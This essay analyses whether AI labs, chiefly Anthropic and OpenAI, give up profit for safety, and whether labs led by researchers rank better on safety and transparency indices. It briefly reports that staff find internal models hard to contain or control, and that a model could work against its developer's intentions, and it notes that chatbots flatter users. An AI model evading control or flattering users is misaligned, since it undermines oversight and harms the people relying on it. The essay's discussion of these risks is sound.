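Three days after Anthropic dropped the promise to stop training, its dispute with the Pentagon led to an open break. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million and let the military use Claude for most purposes, even on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Dario Amodei publicly refused to give them up.

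President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can also keep military contractors from using its products. Anthropic sued. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

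The refusal cost Anthropic less than it had feared. In March its chief financial officer told a court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. The $200 million contract equaled just over 1% of revenue for the half-year. Some government contractors may also have stayed away, though nobody knows how much they would have spent. Anthropic still warns investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

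The refusal also had commercial benefits for Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's free app chart in the following days, and many researchers who had joined the company for its mission would have been angry if it had given in. But Amodei could not have known that the publicity would help, while the threat of a federal ban was plain. OpenAI, in a similar position, signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic's refusal is the hardest decision at either company to explain by profit alone.

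Amodei and his colleagues were also mainly responsible for refusing the Pentagon's terms. There is no public evidence that the trustees took part, and if Amodei had accepted the terms, they could not have directly reversed his decision.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put it on general sale, because the model was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and organizations access, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had anything similar.

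Outside evidence partly supports Anthropic's reason. Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much better the model was than others at finding flaws. The danger therefore justified some caution, though the announcement may have made the model sound more exceptional than it was.

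The restriction lasted about nine weeks. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to all customers, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The company's best model was not on general sale for most of the second quarter, yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled. Anthropic might have earned more by selling Mythos Preview to everyone, but it was already growing about as fast as it could add computing power.

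That shortage suggests a commercial explanation, since a very large model is expensive to run and a company with too few chips might prefer to offer it to only a few customers anyway. The announcement also advertised Anthropic's abilities to banks, software companies and future shareholders, and put it in touch with security staff at many large organizations. A company interested only in profit could well have done the same. The safeguards on Fable 5 are somewhat better evidence of a willingness to give up commercial advantage for safety, because sending a customer's request to a weaker model makes the product worse, even after the publicity has faded.

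### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic tells buyers on the cover of its prospectus that it has a duty to balance profit against its mission. Mowshowitz gives one part of the document the heading "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". The cover statement sounds like a promise, but it also protects the company. If Anthropic delayed a model and the share price fell, shareholders could not easily claim that nobody had warned them. Even a company that did not intend to give up any profit would therefore have a reason to print the same warning.

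Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow the development of more powerful models only together with the rest of the industry. Its core business plan is to have AI do more and more of the research that improves AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. That plan leaves little room for Anthropic to pause for long on its own. But a prospectus is written to sell shares, so it may understate what managers would do in an emergency.

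Anthropic also gives investors few ways to tell whether it is balancing public benefit against profit. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that risks take up about 30% of the filing's 240,000 words but appear mainly as possible costs to Anthropic. He adds that the company's reports on public benefit describe effort rather than results. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

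Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's duty to the public. Even if some did, Anthropic still raised a record sum. On the day trading began, Amodei spoke of "an obsession with safety and public benefit" at the company, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). Buyers either accepted that this commitment might reduce their returns or, more likely, did not expect it to reduce them by much.

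### Doubts about the next models

Five days after the listing, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the ones the companies sell, and tests have found them hard to contain or control. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

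OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its models already write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a model working against the company's intentions could damage that work.

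A company that keeps a model internal loses sales, but if the model speeds up research, the company may earn more by using it to build the next one than by renting it to competitors' engineers. So holding back these models would not by itself show that a company had put safety before profit. Deciding not to use them internally either, or to stop training them, would be much stronger evidence. Neither company had announced such a decision by early December.

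### The decisions compared

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust had no publicly known role in most of these decisions. Bodies meant to protect a lab's mission may have influenced some of them in private, as OpenAI's safety committee did when it asked for two models to be delayed. The table shows what research or safety lost from each cut and what the company lost from each restraint.

| Decision | Who took it | What it cost | Guardian known to have acted | Does a commercial motive explain it equally well? |
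|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds promised computing from the Superalignment team and closes it, 2023–2024 | Managers | Much of the promised computing, and both team leaders | No | Yes for the computing, partly for the closure |
| OpenAI closes the Mission Alignment team, February 2026 | Managers | A team of six or seven | No | No, the saving was trivial |
| OpenAI cuts exploratory projects, spring 2026 | Managers, Simo among them | Sora and a separate science group | No | Yes |
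| OpenAI merges safety into research, July 2026 | Chen | A separate line of authority for safety | No | Possibly |
| OpenAI divides Preparedness work among specialists, July 2026 (it denies closing the team) | Managers | Perhaps a single view of catastrophic risks | No | Partly, if the listing was the reason |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October 2026 | Managers | Three researchers, and perhaps open disagreement | No | Unclear, the facts are in dispute |
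| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | The company | Up to about $1 billion for the second pause | The safety committee was to oversee the investigation, but is not known to have ordered a pause | Largely, after two public failures |
| Anthropic drops its promise to stop training alone, February 2026 | The board | Its firmest safety commitment | The policy required consulting the trust, whose advice is unknown | Yes |
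| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Amodei | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other federal business | No | No |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The company | About nine weeks of general sales, and up to $100 million of free use | No | Largely |
| Anthropic tells investors it may forgo profit, October 2026 | Executives and directors | Perhaps a slightly lower share price | No | Yes, the warning also protects it from lawsuits |

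## Do labs led by researchers behave differently?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. One possible explanation is the leaders' training, since a physicist, Dario Amodei, runs Anthropic and an investor runs OpenAI. Amodei had made a broader claim about companies led by scientists a month earlier.

### The claim at Davos

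Amodei and Demis Hassabis spoke together at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked Amodei whether AI companies without a rich parent company could survive until their revenue arrived. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $1 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2025. He added that researchers led both Anthropic and Google, "or the research part of the company", and that they pursued hard scientific problems. "I think those are the kind of companies that are going to succeed," he said.

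This was a prediction about success, and neither man said on stage that scientists behave more responsibly than business people, though both talked about their duties. Hassabis said the industry put too little effort into work like AlphaFold, and that the leading companies had to demonstrate such benefits instead of just talking about them. Both men said they would prefer slower progress. When Minton Beddoes told Amodei he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

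Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war* reports that Hassabis and Amodei were less polite about OpenAI in other interviews that week, after it had decided to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Hassabis found it "interesting" that OpenAI had done so this early and suggested it might need the revenue. Amodei said that Anthropic had no need to "monetize a billion free users". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called Amodei's comments "elitist" and "undemocratic". He said that critics who sold mainly to companies gave little thought to making AI widely available, that someone had to pay for free users' computing, and that Google was the biggest online advertising platform.

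*How the Businessmen Lost the AI Race* (Romero, 2026) treats the attendance list at Davos, which did not include Sam Altman, as a sign that scientists had taken the lead. There are two claims here, that labs led by researchers perform better and that they behave better, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Both claims also depend on Amodei's qualifier. Google is one of his two examples, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a researcher, so it fits only if having a scientist run the laboratory is enough. By that looser standard, OpenAI also fits, because Mark Chen, a researcher, runs its research, and Meta fitted while Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau led FAIR. The looser standard therefore includes the company Amodei was criticizing.

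### Have they succeeded?

The prediction has worked out well for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, its revenue was running at an annual rate of just under $10 billion, according to Sources, well below the $13 billion OpenAI took in that year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue had far surpassed OpenAI's. The two companies' models are much closer in performance. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied for first place.

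Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed several release dates, and Hassabis stepped down as the lab's chief executive in August. Minton Beddoes had said at Davos that a year earlier people thought the lab was lagging behind OpenAI. Hassabis ran it while it lagged, caught up and slipped again, so his scientific training cannot explain those changes.

Scientists who still run large AI companies are also a selected group. Investors often replace technical founders with professional managers, and probably do so more often when the company is doing badly. Looking only at those who stayed makes scientists appear to be better chief executives than they are.

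### Scientist chief executives in other industries

Management researchers have studied the question across far more companies. Emdad Islam and Jason Zein looked at American chief executives who were inventors, meaning they held at least one patent. About one in five high-tech companies had such a leader, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Tech firms outperform with an inventor at the helm*. These companies won more patents, and their patents were more valuable and more influential.

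Perhaps innovative companies simply choose inventors to lead them. So Islam and Zein also looked at what happened when an inventor left, and compared it with changes of chief executive at other companies. The logic is

**effect = (change after an inventor leaves) − (change after another chief executive leaves)**

Suppose a company's yearly patents fall from 100 to 80 after its inventor leaves, while those of similar companies fall from 100 to 95 when they change leaders. The inventor's departure then accounts for a drop of 15 patents, because the other 5 would probably have been lost anyway.

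*Companies with an Inventor CEO Produced Higher Quality Innovation, Study Finds* (2019) reports that, in the real data, patent output and impact fell significantly more after an inventor left, mainly in the technologies the inventor knew from experience. This is fairly good evidence that the leader mattered, but it is not conclusive, because a board that has decided to leave a field may replace an expert CEO at the same time.

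If the result carries over to AI, a scientist's influence should be strongest in the scientist's own field. That would fit Google DeepMind, which under Hassabis excelled at protein science while some of its engineers complained that managers neglected coding. *Inventor CEOs* (Islam and Zein, 2018), an early draft of the study, also raises the concern that inventors may resist ideas from outside their expertise and may be worse at selling what their companies invent.

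Many inventors also founded the companies they lead, and founders differ from hired managers in other ways. In *Til Death Do Us Part*, Fitzgerald (2022) reports that some studies find founders manage worse and are too hard to remove, while many others find that their companies perform better.

None of this research measures restraint. Even a clear finding about patents would not show whether labs led by scientists act with more restraint, because a scientist who makes a lab more inventive may also help it build a dangerous model sooner.

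### Grades for safety

The best-known comparison of AI companies' conduct is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

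The table adds two measures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies disclosed about their main models, and the percentages are averages over 15 topics. The last column is the Future of Life Institute's count of technical safety papers from January 2023 to May 2026.

| Lab | Who leads it | Safety score | Transparency | Safety papers |
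|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A scientist | 2.66 | 52% | 46 |
| OpenAI | An investor | 2.28 | 38% | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | A scientist | 2.01 | 40% | 40 |
| Meta | An entrepreneur | 1.32 | 37% | 9 |
| Zhipu, now called Z.ai | Computer scientists | 0.88 | Not scored | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A technology executive | 0.87 | 29% | 4 |
| xAI | An entrepreneur | 0.65 | 17% | 0 |
| DeepSeek | An engineer and fund manager | 0.47 | 33% | 0 |
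| Mistral | A scientist | 0.33 | 20% | 0 |

Research-led labs came both first (Anthropic) and last (Mistral, whose three founders were all researchers at DeepMind or Meta). With so few labs, which group has the higher average can depend on how one lab is classified. If DeepSeek counts as research-led, the five research-led labs average 1.27 and the other four average 1.28. If DeepSeek counts as a business person's lab instead, the averages are 1.47 and 1.12. If DeepSeek stays in the research-led group but Google is moved out because Pichai runs it, they are 1.09 and 1.43.

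The claim fits the five American companies better. The two research-led labs, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, average 2.34, compared with 1.42 for OpenAI, Meta and xAI. But there are only ten ways to pick two companies out of five, and two of them produce a gap at least this large, so a pair picked at random would show such a gap 20% of the time. Even if the research-led labs had ranked first and second, there would be a 10% probability of that happening by chance.

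The scores are also rough. The experts relied mainly on public documents, could not check what companies reported, and chose their own weights. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the first five places. xAI had answered in earlier editions and came fourth in the previous one, as Fortune (2025) reported, but this time it did not answer and came seventh. Part of the score probably reflects whether a company answered the survey, although careful companies may be more willing to answer, and xAI had also let its chatbot produce sexual images of minors, which may have lowered its score.

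Publishing a model's weights, a practice with academic roots, may also lower safety scores. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral all release open weights.

Whether a lab's leader had trained as a researcher made no visible difference to the most demanding promise, which was to stop alone if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option of a pause, and Hassabis has said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute says every such offer depends on other companies, including Chinese ones, stopping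 at the same time.

### Scores for transparency

Wan and colleagues measured only whether 13 companies disclosed 100 specific items, such as the amount of computing used in training. Two team members scored every item separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

Anthropic, the research-led lab, clearly did better than OpenAI on disclosure. It disclosed everything OpenAI did except a program of rewards for reporting flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data, and it also disclosed things OpenAI did not. Anthropic did better even though companies that prepare their own report tend to score higher, and only OpenAI prepared one.

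Google's record was weaker. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google published the technical documents for Gemini 2.5 late, and that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Hassabis still led Google DeepMind at the time.

Wan and colleagues list how many points six companies lost between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic lost 5, Google 6 and Mistral 37, an average of 16. Amazon lost 2, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, an average of 15. Some of these losses come from a harder test, in which only nine of the 100 items were unchanged, but all six companies faced the same new items.

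The scores describe the companies' main models in May 2025, and all of the companies have since replaced them. The scores also measure how much a company discloses, not how careful it is. A company could get a point for explaining a weak safeguard, while a rival that kept a better one secret would get nothing.

### Counting safety papers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the most papers on technical safety, with 46 and 40. OpenAI published 28, and the other three research-led labs published none. The institute counted work on preventing extreme risks, such as studies of how models deceive people, and left out papers on ordinary errors.

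These totals are not adjusted for the size of each lab. Google DeepMind has many more researchers than Anthropic had in 2023, so its 40 papers are probably a smaller share of its effort. Anthropic's annual output of such papers rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to 9.

A fairer measure might be the share of a lab's research that concerns safety. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke had an AI model sort the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share devoted to safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, the opposite of what their reputations suggest. But readers pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate site that Finke had not searched, and that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable.

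Unpublished research matters because secrecy can make a lab look more focused on safety than it is. Suppose a lab finishes 20 safety papers and 80 capabilities papers each year. If it publishes all the safety papers and 20 of the capabilities papers, safety makes up half of what outsiders see. If it publishes only 5 of the capabilities papers the next year, that share rises to 80%, even though the lab is doing the same research.

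### Advertisers or business customers

The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI might come from their customers rather than their leaders. Anthropic sells mostly to companies, which want a model that follows instructions and keeps their data private. OpenAI built its business on ChatGPT, and advertisers pay more when people spend longer with a product. A chatbot that flatters its users may keep them talking, and one of the institute's reviewers linked such flattery to cases of psychosis and suicide.

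A popular consumer product also creates more opportunities for harm. Suppose two chatbots each contribute to a serious injury for one user in 10 million. The first, with a billion users, would be involved in 100 injuries, and the second, with 50 million users, in 5. The first company would face many more lawsuits even though its product was equally safe for each user. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The safety index counts such incidents, so it partly measures the size of a company's consumer business.

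Scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) differ much more by business model than by kind of leader. The index classes IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon as selling mainly to businesses. These four average about 68 points out of 100, with IBM at 95, while the other nine companies average under 30.

Something other than selling to businesses may have made these four companies open. All four had agreed to prepare their own reports, which tends to raise a score. Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues approached did not take part and were not scored, including one that said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. Amazon's score of 39 points was also no better than the average.

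Advertising does not easily explain Google's safety ranking. Google earns most of its money from ads, yet Google DeepMind came third for safety, well ahead of labs with no advertising business. OpenAI will be a useful test because most of its revenue now comes from business customers. If customers shape a lab's conduct, OpenAI should start to behave more like Anthropic, even with Altman in charge.

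### Parents, age and legal form

A rich parent company does not guarantee good conduct. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratories and Alibaba Cloud all have one, and their safety scores range from 2.01 to 0.87. xAI, now part of SpaceX, scored 0.65. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists it under its new name, SpaceXAI. Its grade fell after it joined SpaceX, but the change of owner did not put anyone new in charge because Musk already controlled both companies.

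The safety scores correlate more closely with a lab's age than with its type of leadership. The three labs with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023, and the six older labs all passed. A young company has had less time to hire safety researchers and write policies, and it may feel more pressure to catch up. Youth is a poor excuse, though, because Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, when it was less than three years old, while DeepSeek and Mistral still had none of their own at about the same age.

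The results for legal form are also hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two public benefit corporations among the nine, came first and second, but the index gives credit for legal structures meant to put safety before profit, so part of that result follows from how the institute defined good conduct. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but it gave up that status the following year. As a division of a larger company, xAI now has much the same legal position as Google DeepMind, which scored three times as high.

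### Who chooses to work there

Scientists may prefer to work for other scientists. Keld Laursen and colleagues argue in *Experience Matters* that a company gets more from the academics it hires when one of its top managers is a scientist, partly because universities and companies expect different things of researchers. A researcher-led lab could therefore publish more safety work because of the people it attracts, even if its leader makes the same decisions a businessperson would.

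When researchers move between labs, the labs can also look more different without anyone doing more or less safety research. Suppose two labs each publish 20 safety papers a year, and the researchers who write 5 of the first lab's papers move to the second. The labs then publish 15 and 25, so the second appears far more committed to safety, though the total is still 40. This has happened on a small scale. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI earlier.

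Leaders' beliefs about AI risk may matter more than whether they are scientists. Amodei and Hassabis both worried about advanced AI before they had anything to sell. LeCun, who is at least as distinguished a researcher, has long dismissed the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and the institute's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders downplay the most serious risks. An expert panel chosen by an organization that takes those risks seriously will naturally give higher grades to labs whose leaders share its concern. But concern alone is not enough, since Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and xAI still received a failing grade.

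### Too many explanations for nine labs

Training, customers, parent company, age, legal form and beliefs give at least six possible explanations. Even if each had only two values, there would be

**2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64**

possible kinds of lab, and the index covers nine. Anthropic has a scientist in charge, business customers, no parent company, a special legal structure and a staff who largely came for the mission. Its high score is evidence for all of these explanations at once, and so it does little to separate them.

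Comparing similar labs rules out some other explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI are both independent American public benefit corporations, and the same people helped build both. Anthropic scores 0.38 points higher, roughly the difference between a C and a C+, but the two labs differ in their leaders, customers and who guards their missions. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud work under the same Chinese rules. Tsinghua scientists started Zhipu and a large internet company owns Alibaba Cloud, but their scores differ by only 0.01 points. Neither has its own safety framework, and the institute attributes both grades largely to Chinese regulation.

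### The same lab before and after

Following one lab through a change of leader or funder is more informative, because much else about the lab stays the same. Meta is the clearest case so far. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that LeCun left in November 2025 after disagreeing with the company's decision to concentrate on language models. By then Alexandr Wang, an entrepreneur, was running Meta's AI work. Meta came sixth in the safety index that December and fourth the following July.

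Meta's grade rose after LeCun, its most eminent scientist, left. The improvement was probably due more to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, which led several companies to publish fuller safety frameworks, including a new one from Meta in April 2026. LeCun also had not controlled Meta's main models for years. Still, the rise is the opposite of what we would expect if leadership by researchers improved a lab's conduct.

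A lab can change a great deal under the same chief executive. Among the six companies that the transparency index has scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to sixth in 2025 and OpenAI fell from second to fifth, though Zuckerberg and Altman ran them throughout. Anthropic, also under the same leader, rose from fourth to second. Competition and the need for money changed much more over those two years than the leaders' backgrounds did.

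DeepSeek and Google DeepMind will soon provide better tests. DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026, just after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. Its founder, Liang, is still in charge, so the next edition could show whether a new funder changes how the lab behaves. Google DeepMind's funder has not changed, but Koray Kavukcuoglu has taken over daily operations from Hassabis. Both men are scientists, so any change in the lab's conduct would more likely come from its closer ties to Google's products than from its leader's training.
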